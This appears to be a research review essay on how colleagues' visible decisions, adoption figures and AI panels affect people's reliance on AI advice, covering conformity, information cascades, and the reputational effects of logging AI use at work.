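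These comparisons are much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the others. The researchers assigned the button at random, but people decided for themselves whether to press it. Matching can balance age and education but not traits nobody measured, such as how suspicious a person already was of the AI. Suspicious people would ask for second opinions more often and follow fewer of the AI's mistakes, even if those opinions had no effect. The samples are also small. The 31 people together faced 155 wrong verdicts, so the fall from 61% to 47% amounts to about 22 decisions.

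The two analyses are also hard to reconcile. Taken together, participants who could ask for the 77% trio's verdicts under-relied on the AI more than the control group did. But the published averages imply that those who did ask had an under-reliance rate of about 20%, the same as their matched controls. The rise therefore seems to come mostly from people who never saw a second opinion. Perhaps seeing the button made them suspect that the AI needed checking. Or perhaps the matched controls were less typical than they looked, which would cast doubt on the favourable comparison too.

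A better test would randomly assign participants to different rules for when second opinions appear. One group could get them on cases where the AI reports low confidence, and another could get the same number on randomly chosen cases. Lu and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide when to show a second opinion. If the break-even point of about 66% is roughly right, one should appear only when the AI's chance of being right is below that. This would work only if the AI's stated confidence was reliable.

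### Conversations and summaries of peers' decisions

When users see only another person's verdict, that person cannot explain it. *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (Alsobay, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, tested two richer kinds of social information in a preregistered randomised experiment. People made a series of decisions with advice from an algorithm, and some could talk directly with others or see a summary of their peers' decisions. The experiment also examined whether the effect of this social information depended on performance feedback and on explanations of the algorithm's individual predictions.

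On average, neither conversations nor summaries directly affected trust in the algorithm, but they changed how much feedback and model explanations affected it. Suppose, for example, that people working alone rate their trust at 50 out of 100 without feedback and 60 with it, while people who see their peers' decisions rate it at 53 and 57. Average trust is 55 in both groups, so seeing peers' decisions has no average effect, but it reduces the effect of feedback from 10 points to 4.

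This matters for the 2021 proposal, which shows colleagues' decisions beside a model explanation, because a company can't assume that each will have the effect it had alone. The combined display would be useful if it made misleading explanations less influential, but harmful if it did the same to accurate feedback.

Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the algorithm's advice. This is some of the best evidence against expecting much from social information, because people in conversation can exchange reasons as well as verdicts. It is weaker evidence against the case for crew knowledge, because two people who have the same facts may notice something by talking, but neither can tell the other about a client they once worked with.

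Alsobay's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Toward an Integrative Study of Human-AI Interaction*, again concludes that social information changed the effects of feedback and explanations without making predictions more accurate. Another experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing crew knowledge. It used hidden profile tasks, in which each group member knows different facts and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. When a large language model led the discussion, the groups shared more information, and a wider range of it, but their decisions were no better.

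The language model ran a discussion rather than recommending an answer, so the study did not test reliance on AI advice. But it adds to the doubt about whether supplying missing facts is enough to improve decisions.

### How many others use the algorithm

The second block of the 2021 pricing screen showed how many teammates had sold at the AI's price. Two experiments have tested related information, the share of earlier users who chose to use an algorithm at all.

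In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved timed mazes for money and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Telling them about other people's adoption of the algorithm affected whether they bought it more than telling them how accurate it was. This is a little worrying, because a buyer usually needs to know the accuracy, and earlier buyers may have known no more than the participants did.

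Alexander and colleagues used physiological measurements to estimate how mentally engaged participants were. Those who adopted the algorithm without any information about it were less engaged and did worse at the mazes than those who adopted it after learning about others' use. The researchers conclude that users need a reason to monitor an algorithm. But participants chose whether to buy it, so those who bought it knowing nothing about it may have differed from those who bought it after hearing about others' use. The evidence that the information affected performance is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affected adoption.

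Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, asked 254 people to forecast ten prices of a stock. Before forecasting, they made a single choice about whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on an algorithm's. Everyone read that the algorithm had come within 10% of the real price in 6 out of 10 past cases. Half also read that few earlier participants had chosen it, and the other half read that most had. The algorithm was chosen by 52% of those told that few had chosen it and 65% of those told that most had (p = 0.030).

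Both adoption figures were real and came from a small pilot survey in which Judek divided people by how much they liked dealing with technology. About 36% of the keener half had chosen the algorithm, compared with 71% of the less keen half. Both figures described the same algorithm, so the difference between them did not reflect its quality, but it still changed many participants' decisions. A company could influence decisions in the same way without lying, by reporting adoption in whichever department liked the tool best.

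Following the majority was the better choice in this experiment, because the algorithm's average error was about 9%, against 19% for people who relied on their own forecasts. Its forecasts earned an average bonus of $0.83, against $0.51 for theirs. Raising the algorithm's use by 13 percentage points would therefore be worth about 4 cents a person, if those who switched were typical forecasters. With a bad algorithm, the same message would have cost them money. Every group saw an adoption figure, so the experiment can't show whether the high figure encouraged people to use the algorithm or the low one discouraged them.

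### Advice from an algorithm or from a crowd

When colleagues and an AI disagree, a user has to decide which to believe. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, studied a simpler version of this choice in three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people in all. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice differed only in its label, which attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people.

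The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This difference was about 0.04 larger on difficult photographs, and that increase was almost the same in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each person received both kinds of advice on different photographs, people favoured the algorithm only on the difficult ones.

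The third experiment included bad advice, which was double the true number. People gave it less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they penalized the algorithm more for its errors. Both reductions were modest given how large the errors were.

These results suggest that users may give colleagues less weight than the AI on hard cases. That could be a problem for crew knowledge if a case is hard because the AI lacks some information. But the results may not apply to colleagues, because many people would expect software to be good at counting heads in a photograph, and a colleague who knows a client is a better source about that client than 5,000 strangers. Bogert and colleagues also never showed both sources together on one photograph, so their experiments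 compare how much people rely on each kind of advice but don't show how much a crowd's disagreement would reduce reliance on an algorithm.

### The missing test of the full display

An early experiment, *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019), used "social transparency" to mean information about the people affected by an AI, rather than about its users. In it, 320 people rated descriptions of an AI that helped to plan meals or set prison sentences. In some versions, information about the recommendations made for other customers or defendants would be available. Weisz later co-wrote the 2021 proposal, which applied the term to users.

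Promising this information raised the average trustworthiness rating from 2.2 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. A description of how developers had trained and tested the model raised it from 2.0 to 2.4. Participants never saw the information and made no decisions with it, so the experiment shows only that people find the promise slightly reassuring.

Two more recent papers each include part of what such an experiment needs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions and could change them after seeing advice, and the researchers measured both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. However, all the advice came from several AIs, with none from human colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes peers who observe one another's use of AI, but only in a computer simulation, and it presents its results as hypotheses for experiments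 on real people.

As of December 2026, no published randomised experiment appears to test the full display, showing who did what, when and why, on cases with known right answers. Existing experiments mostly show what other people did, as a bare verdict or an adoption rate. They give limited information about who those people were, through labels, and cover their reasons only where people could talk. None tests whether dates help people discount old decisions, or whether seeing the outcomes of colleagues' past decisions helps people judge whom to believe.

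An easy first step would be to repeat the film-review experiment with a sentence from each peer explaining their verdict. Lu and colleagues recommend adding reasons. These might help people choose between a peer and the AI, because a peer who is right can often point to a telling line in the review, while a peer who is wrong may struggle to. To test crew knowledge, the researchers would also have to give some peers a fact that the AI and the participant don't have, because everything relevant to judging a film review is already on the screen.

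| Experiment | Information shown | Effect on reliance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first experiment: 428 people, film reviews | A stranger's verdict on every review | Less over-reliance, more under-reliance | No significant change |
| Lu and colleagues, second experiment: 516 people, film reviews | The same verdicts, labelled as human or AI | Less over-reliance in three of four groups, more under-reliance in all four; label made no significant difference | Lower in two of four groups |
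| Lu and colleagues, third experiment: 336 people, film reviews | A stranger's verdict on request | More under-reliance; less over-reliance only in the matched comparison | No significant change |
| Alsobay, 2024: series of decisions with an algorithm | Conversations or summaries of peers' decisions | No average effect on trust; changed the effects of feedback and explanations | No detected effect on how well people used advice |
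| Alexander and colleagues: timed mazes | Others' adoption of the algorithm | More effect on adoption than accuracy information had | Better performance among adopters, who chose to adopt |
| Judek: 254 people, stock prices | Low or high adoption by others | 52% against 65% chose the algorithm | Algorithm's forecasts were better, so higher use helped |
| Bogert and colleagues: 1,500 people, counting people in photographs | Advice labelled as an algorithm's or a crowd's | More weight on the algorithm, especially on hard photographs | Not a test of adding peers to AI advice |
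| Kornowicz and colleagues: imagined consulting job | Whether colleagues or the boss normally use AI | Not measured; less regret about using AI where it was normal | Not measured |
| Ashoori and Weisz: 320 people, imagined AI systems | A promise of information about recommendations for others | Not measured; slightly higher rated trust | Not measured |

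## How seeing others' judgements leads to conformity, and what reduces it

In the stock-price experiment, more people chose the algorithm after reading that most earlier participants had chosen it, even though that figure depended on which participants the researcher had counted. People follow others for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for the others.

People may treat others' choices as evidence. If three colleagues accepted a price, they may have checked it and found it fair. *More Isn't Always Better* calls this informational conformity, a term from psychology, and contrasts it with normative conformity, in which people go along with a group to win acceptance or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. At work those consequences include blame, so a seller may copy colleagues without believing they are right. People also defer to rank. An employee may treat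 a director's decision as evidence because directors tend to know more, or may follow it because it makes the same decision permissible.

All three produce the same click on "accept", so researchers can't tell them apart from a log of decisions. They could with an experiment, for example by varying whether the colleagues will see the user's decision.

### Transitive trust and the warning about hiring

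Ehsan and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons for transitive trust, which means trusting the AI because trusted colleagues accept its recommendations. A security analyst said that "people are trained to believe [their] peers and trust them". A doctor said that "hierarchy matters", and a designer described seniority in sales as a source of "precedence and permission for doing the right thing".

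Peers' judgement can be evidence about the AI, but permission to use it can't, because a director can let staff follow the tool without checking it. The evidence from peers also gets weaker as it passes through more people. If I trust the tool because you use it, and you use it because the director does, then whether my trust is justified depends on whether the director ever examined the tool closely.

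Some participants worried that users would conform to the majority, or follow someone senior or a friend. The manager in human resources thought groupthink, in which members stop questioning what the group believes, would be "much more consequential" there. Transitive trust does seem risky in hiring, because a company rarely finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed. A team that wrongly agrees with the AI about some kind of applicant may therefore never see evidence of its mistake, whereas sellers who agree on a bad price lose some sales and can learn from that.

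### Three acceptances that may mean nothing

Suppose an AI that recommends whether to escalate security alerts is right 75% of the time. An analyst is considering an alert on which three colleagues have already accepted the AI's recommendation. How likely is that recommendation to be right?

If each colleague judged the alert independently, and such judgements are right 70% of the time, their agreement is strong evidence. The odds that the AI is right start at 3 to 1. Each colleague is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to agree with a right recommendation as with a wrong one, so the odds become

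3 × (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 38 to 1,

which is a chance of about 97%. But if each colleague simply accepted whatever the AI recommended, they would have accepted a wrong recommendation just as readily, and the chance stays at 75%. The screen shows three acceptances in both cases.

| How the three acceptances came about | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| All three judged independently | 97% |
| One judged independently and two copied | 88% |
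| All three accepted without judging | 75% |
| Unknown, with the first and third rows equally likely beforehand | 80% |

The last row is lower than the halfway point of 86% because unanimous agreement with the AI is a sign that nobody checked. Three independent judges would all agree with it only about 26% of the time, while three people who accept everything would always agree.

Under these assumptions, the analyst should be more confident in the AI if one colleague had rejected the recommendation than if all three had accepted it. The rejection would show that this team's members judge cases themselves, and two independent acceptances against one rejection would put the AI's chance of being right at 88%. In real teams a rejection is less conclusive, because people who mostly copy will sometimes reject something.

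Judgements that share a source of error are also not independent, even if the colleagues never talked to each other. If a mislabelled server misled the AI and all three colleagues, their agreement justifies much less than 97% confidence.

### Information cascades

People can end up copying others even when each of them reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a cascade as a point where a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, is to do the same regardless of their own information.

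In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worth having. Each person has a private signal, which is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The first person follows their own signal. The second makes the same choice as the first if their own signal agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even with a contrary signal, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The third choice therefore adds no information, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third and should also adopt, as should everyone after them.

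When p is 0.7, their formulas give a 79% chance that a cascade has started after two people, and a 25% chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice. A majority vote among eleven people who judged separately would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Adding more voters would reduce that further, but adding people to a cascade doesn't make it more likely to be right.

An AI can start a cascade with its first user. If the analyst's colleagues are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, a colleague who privately disagrees with the AI should still give it a 56% chance of being right, and so should accept its answer. The next colleague learns nothing from that acceptance and does the same. All three might have privately disagreed with the AI, which would leave it only a 19% chance of being right, but the log would still show three acceptances.

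Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see the signals behind earlier choices. In that version, someone who acts against their own signal still reveals it to others, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes what people do. I think this is the best theoretical argument for the comment box in the 2021 design. If a seller accepts a price but writes "looks high for this client", the next seller sees a doubt that the acceptance alone would have hidden. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that actions may be more credible than words, and a worried employee could write a doubt on every entry to protect themselves.

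Cascades are also fragile because they are based on very little information. A single audited case, or a note from someone who knows much more than the others, may end one.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, gave participants private draws from one of two urns and paid them to guess, publicly and in turn, which urn it was. In most rounds where the early guesses leaned one way, rational cascades formed, in which participants had good reason to follow earlier guesses over their own draws. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people were weighing the evidence and found that a simple rule, "follow your own signal", explained their choices much better than rational weighing did.

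If people rely on their own signals more than theory recommends, cascades should be rarer and slower to form. This is only partly reassuring, because participants in an urn experiment get a signal without effort, while an analyst has to spend time on an alert to form a view of it. The likelier failure at work is that people don't form a view at all.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

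In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or no information about the others' answers. The researchers paid for accuracy and offered no reward for agreeing.

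Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing others' answers made students' estimates much less varied without making the group's collective estimate significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range of answers. The researchers scored its position from 6, when it lay between the two middle answers, down to 0, when it lay outside the range of all twelve. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point. Yet the students' confidence rose compared with that of students who saw no one else's answers.

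An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to show who loses from this:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

All three terms are averages of squares. Suppose three sellers guess that a client will pay $80, $100 and $150, and the client would actually pay $120. Their average guess is $110, so the collective error is 10², or 100. The diversity is 867 and the average individual error is 967. If all three now see the average and adopt it, each seller's error falls to 100, but the group's average is no closer to the truth. A manager who asks them will hear $110 three times and won't learn that one seller first guessed $150, which hinted that the price might be higher.

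So when diversity falls and the collective error doesn't change, individuals must have become more accurate on average. The students seem to have benefited from seeing each other's estimates, though Lorenz and colleagues rightly stress the harm to anyone consulting the group. A display of colleagues' decisions could likewise help each seller a little while making the record less useful to the next one.

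Lorenz and colleagues also found a hint that people wish not to stand out. In their experiment, students' first answers, given before they had seen anyone else's, varied less when they knew that others would see them. The researchers suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy about an answer far from everyone else's.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, later reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people. They found that influence could help a crowd as well as harm it, depending on how the first estimates were distributed and how far influence was concentrated in a few people. Influence is concentrated in this way in a workplace where everybody reads the director's entry, and this could help or harm the team depending on its first estimates.

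Early reactions can have lasting effects outside the laboratory. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly raised or lowered the starting ratings of comments on a news site. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. An artificial boost made users 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial negative ratings had no lasting effect. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, explains in a short summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some users corrected the negative ratings while others added to them, and that the two reactions cancelled out.

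Kuro's sellers used "+1" marks in much the same way. If the same asymmetry held there, an early "+1" on a bad comment would tend to attract more of them. But voting on a news site takes almost no effort and nobody loses a sale by doing it, so the effect was probably not the same size among the sellers.

### Conformity to machines

Most of these people were copying other people, but someone who follows an AI's mistake may be conforming to the AI. The two pressures can reinforce each other when colleagues have accepted the AI's recommendation, or conflict when colleagues have rejected it.

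In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, participants heard everyone around them give the same plainly wrong answer to an easy visual question, and went along with it in 37% of trials. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, replaced the group with an AI. In four studies, 1,445 online workers sorted images, a task simple enough to do perfectly without help, but a substantial share still followed the AI's wrong recommendations. Liel and Zalmanson (2023), in *TURNING OFF YOUR BETTER JUDGEMENT*, had earlier reported three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks and followed an AI more often than they followed people who gave identical advice.

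The 2025 paper attributes part of this conformity to normative pressure, measured as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. Although an AI can't take offence, people may feel that an employer who supplies one expects them to follow it, and online workers depend on employers to approve their work. This measure is less convincing than the main finding, because people who had just followed an obvious mistake might report discomfort to make sense of what they did. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life, which is somewhat reassuring for decisions about million-dollar deals and firewall ports.

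*More Isn't Always Better* examines how people respond when several AIs agree. Its 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each correct in exactly 70% of cases. The table shows what participants who saw three AIs did when most of the AIs contradicted their first answer.

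| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: AIs split 2–1 | Switched to a right answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to a right answer: AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI dissented, people were much more resistant to a wrong majority, but also much less willing to learn from a right one. Final accuracy on these disagreements was no better when the AIs were split, and if anything slightly worse. The researchers did not randomize whether the AIs agreed. Unanimous AIs were more often right, probably because those cases were easier, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the dissent.

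People made better decisions on the income and dating tasks with three AIs than with one, but they did not do significantly better with five than with one. When five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

The paper argues that people switched partly because they counted others' judgements as evidence and partly because they felt pressure, but its evidence for pressure is thin. Average ratings of felt pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings were significantly related to switching in only one of the nine groups in the main study. In a follow-up with 88 new participants, giving three AIs human names, photographs and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. That result tells us little about how people would respond to a named sales director, who can affect their careers.

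The point about independence applies even more strongly to AIs. These AIs were decision trees built from the same 500 training cases, so they probably shared some mistakes. Five copies of one model that agree should count as one opinion, and *More Isn't Always Better* warns that someone could create an "artificial majority" by copying an AI many times.

### If everyone can copy

Copying saves effort, so a display that makes copying easier could reduce the number of people who check anything themselves. Alan Rogers explored a version of this problem in a 1988 simulation. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) rebuilds the simulation and adds an AI.

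The simulated world has 1,000 agents and one best way to behave, which has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent can try to learn the best behaviour alone, which succeeds about 63% of the time after accounting for a penalty on learning alone, or copy another agent at random without that penalty. Copying works only if the other agent is using the best behaviour and that behaviour hasn't just changed.

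When few agents copy, copying has an advantage because most of the agents they copy have learned for themselves. Agents that do well survive more often and pass on their way of learning, so copying spreads. Fewer agents then learn for themselves, more of the behaviour available to copy is out of date, and copying loses its advantage. The population settles where both methods do equally well, with about 58% of agents behaving correctly, the same share as if nobody could copy. When Collins and colleagues let agents learn from a free AI that had itself learned from the whole population, the share stayed at 58%.

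In a sales team, a salesperson might learn alone by phoning the client, or copy by accepting a price because three colleagues did. The model suggests that easier copying may leave the team no better informed, but not that it makes them worse informed. A company might be happy with equally good prices for less work.

The agents also copy without seeing who investigated, when, or why, which the 2021 display would show. Collins and colleagues describe a way around the paradox from earlier research, in which learners copy or investigate depending on which looks more promising. Dates and reasons could help people make that choice, but only if somebody on the team still phones clients. Collins and colleagues also consider a version in which learning from the AI weakens an agent's own ability to learn, much as some of RadPlan's users said had happened to them.

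### How a precedent can help someone reject a wrong AI

Social validation, the reassurance of having a precedent, can also help people disagree with the AI. One analyst whom Ehsan and colleagues interviewed felt that you "can't just say no to the AI", and a data scientist thought that colleagues' past reasons could "give [humans] a justification to reject the machine". If people follow a machine's obvious mistakes partly because disagreeing is uncomfortable, seeing that a respected colleague has disagreed might make it easier for them to do the same.

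I find it plausible that a precedent makes analysts more willing to act on their doubts about the AI, and this may be the most useful effect conformity can have here. But acting on doubts helps only when they are right more often than wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time and analysts are right 70% of the time, an analyst who disagrees with the AI is right only 44% of the time. If a precedent leads such analysts to act on every doubt, they will make more mistakes than if they had kept deferring to the AI.

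Two independent doubts about the same alert together lower the chance that the AI is right to 36%, so rejecting the alert becomes the better choice. Neither analyst's own doubt is enough to justify rejecting it, but both analysts would be justified if they could see each other's doubts. A log of acceptances wouldn't show those doubts, and neither would a director's rejection of a different recommendation last month, which gives analysts permission to disagree but no evidence about today's alert.

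A visible objection can also be wrong. In the film-review experiment, strangers' disagreement made people reject more of the AI's verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Social validation is therefore most valuable where people have good private reasons to reject the AI but are afraid to act on them, such as knowing that a client's budget is frozen.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

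Asking users for their own judgement first is the most obvious remedy, but it has protected them poorly in experiments. The students in Zurich answered alone before seeing anyone else's estimate and still converged. People facing the panels of AIs also answered first, and they gave up many correct answers when the AIs were unanimous. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first answer. Spillner and colleagues did include one, in a study with a single AI and no judgements from other people, and found that people who committed to an answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong advice.

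Storing a user's first judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation or anyone else's decision could still give later readers an independent opinion to count, even if the user then went along with the AI or the other users. People wouldn't want to do this for every alert, but a company could ask for it on a random one in ten and calculate its agreement figures from those.

That would also make it possible to mark who judged independently. The mark would have to be limited to people who had seen neither the AI's recommendation nor other people's entries, because three colleagues who each saw only the AI can still all be copying it. Related statistical work is encouraging. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how much people are swayed by others, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial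 Predictions* cites a finding that selecting the predictions of people who resist influence made the collective estimate more accurate. But these methods are for analysts combining answers, and they don't test whether users would pay attention to a label. People may also resist influence because they are stubborn rather than well informed.

Researchers have tested only part of the case for showing reasons before totals. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the truth ended up further from the centre of the estimates when students saw only the average than when they saw every answer. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, made a similar comparison and found that accuracy improved about as much either way. Participants in both experiments saw numbers without reasons, so neither experiment shows whether a written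 reason makes people think harder about a case. Hiding the count of acceptances and "+1" marks until the user has opened a few comments would take little work, and the news-site experiment gives some reason to try it.

There is better evidence for showing dissent, though most of that evidence involves strangers and machines. Seeing dissent reliably makes people follow the majority less. Whether it improves their decisions depends on how often the dissenter is right, and a close split may just confuse them. A display that summarizes judgements should keep real objections visible and show the outcome beside them when it is known. Inventing objections to keep users alert would be a mistake, because users would learn to ignore the real ones.

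Replacing names with general profiles such as a job title, as some interview participants suggested, protects privacy but still shows rank. To reduce deference, a designer would have to hide the title. No experiment here has varied a colleague's rank and measured how readily people followed the AI when it was wrong. Hiding rank also has drawbacks, because seniority sometimes indicates knowledge, and a seller may need to know who has the authority to approve a discount. Revealing the title only after the user has read the colleague's reason might keep most of the benefit of hiding it.

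Participants also suggested showing colleagues' entries only on request, which would let people form a view before looking. In the film-review experiment, however, most people never asked for a second opinion, and those who did were barely better than chance at choosing when to ask. People who are confidently wrong have little reason to ask, so an on-request display will probably miss many of the cases where a colleague could have helped.

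## What the display does to the people whose decisions are shown

A colleague who rejects the AI's price and explains why helps the next seller, but also leaves a lasting record with their name on it. Other people can learn from the entry and ask the colleague to justify it, and a manager can read a hundred such entries and judge the colleague's work. A colleague who knows this may decide differently.

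The same log can be used for audits and for surveillance. A security analyst in the interview study told Ehsan and colleagues that the comments would be "extremely important for audits and postmortems after an attack", but also warned of "a dark side" in organisations that like to watch their staff. Both uses need the same names, dates and actions, so an employer that keeps the log for audits can't easily rule out surveillance and can only limit who looks at the records and why.

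Other participants feared exposing their past performance, or thought someone might coerce them into sharing it. A cybersecurity designer asked, "Do I really want this info about me?" Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, while many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns. Sales teams may be used to knowing one another's results, whereas a doctor's decision to override an AI could come up in a lawsuit.

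### Deciding while someone watches

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people follow an AI less when they expect someone to look at how they used it. Online, 220 people in the United States each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". After answering each one, they saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from their answer. Everyone earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was right.

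All participants had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review had no effect on their pay, but 42 people in this group said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group.

In a larger follow-up, *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for much the same task and offered about 30% of them a second job at twice the pay. A human resources specialist scored anonymous profiles to help decide who got it. Every profile showed the worker's final accuracy, and two thirds of them also showed how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew the specialist had instructions to look for people who would be most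 accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help.

| | 2025: no review of AI use | 2025: review of AI use | 2026: AI use private | 2026: AI use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

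In both experiments, people who expected scrutiny switched to the AI's answer less often and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Their first answers were not significantly better, although the freelancers spent about two seconds longer on each. They were also no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. To check this, Almog took the freelancers whose AI use was private and simulated undoing 14% of their switches at random. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of the freelancers whose AI use was visible.

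The loss of accuracy depends on the AI being much better than the people. No freelancer working alone was more accurate than the AI, so switching to its answer less often was very likely to hurt. If the AI had been wrong in most disagreements, the same reluctance would have helped.

In the first experiment, the effect came mainly from ethnic minority participants, and white participants showed no response. If this pattern had held, it would have been a serious objection to visible records, but the follow-up, with twice as many people, found no sign that any one ethnic group accounted for the result.

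Observers in these experiments saw only how often someone had followed the AI, not why. Comments might reduce the effect, because a seller who can write "I checked this with the client" has less reason to fear that accepting the AI's price looks lazy. But the effect may be hard to remove. Half of the freelancers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, and they held back from following the AI just as much as the other half.

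### How colleagues judge people who use AI

The freelancers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked 93 of them to score other workers' profiles, offering more pay if the people they scored highly went on to do well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point out of 100, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Following the AI three more times therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This penalises people for taking good advice, though some of the penalty may be sensible, because if two people have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right alone.

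*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that employees expect to look lazier and less competent if they get help from AI than if they get it elsewhere, and that other people do judge them that way. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

Disclosing AI use seems to lower trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this effect in 13 experiments, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports that trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers who had used it. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's work didn't prevent the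 fall. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. A display that automatically publishes people's decisions to accept AI output may feel more like exposure than disclosure, especially to employees who never agreed to it.

Most of these findings may overstate the penalty for accepting a price from a company's own tool. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI is illegitimate, and an employer who tells everyone to consult a tool makes using it more legitimate. But a seller who accepts every price without reading it could still look lazy.

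Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in the United Kingdom 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying another person's £1 bonus. That person had earned it by counting emojis in five grids, with or without a language model's help. On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus when the person had no access to the model, and 36% when the person had used it for all five grids.

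The task probably makes AI use look worse than it would in an office, because the whole job was counting and the model did it. Participants also judged 13 cases that differed only in AI use, which drew their attention to it. Still, they destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of people who said they had never used the model, but 9.7% when they could see that this was true. A log can therefore help people who work without AI, because others believe the log more readily than those people's word, but it also exposes heavy users.

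The penalty also varies between workplaces. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian, in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. Atlassian's own account, *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, adds that disclosing AI use earns trust in some workplaces and suspicion in others.

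### Pressure to use more AI

At some technology companies, employees worry about using too little AI. Managers there track and reward heavy use with internal leaderboards, which rank people by how many tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) they use. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) dates the practice to early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers. Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching the counts anyway.

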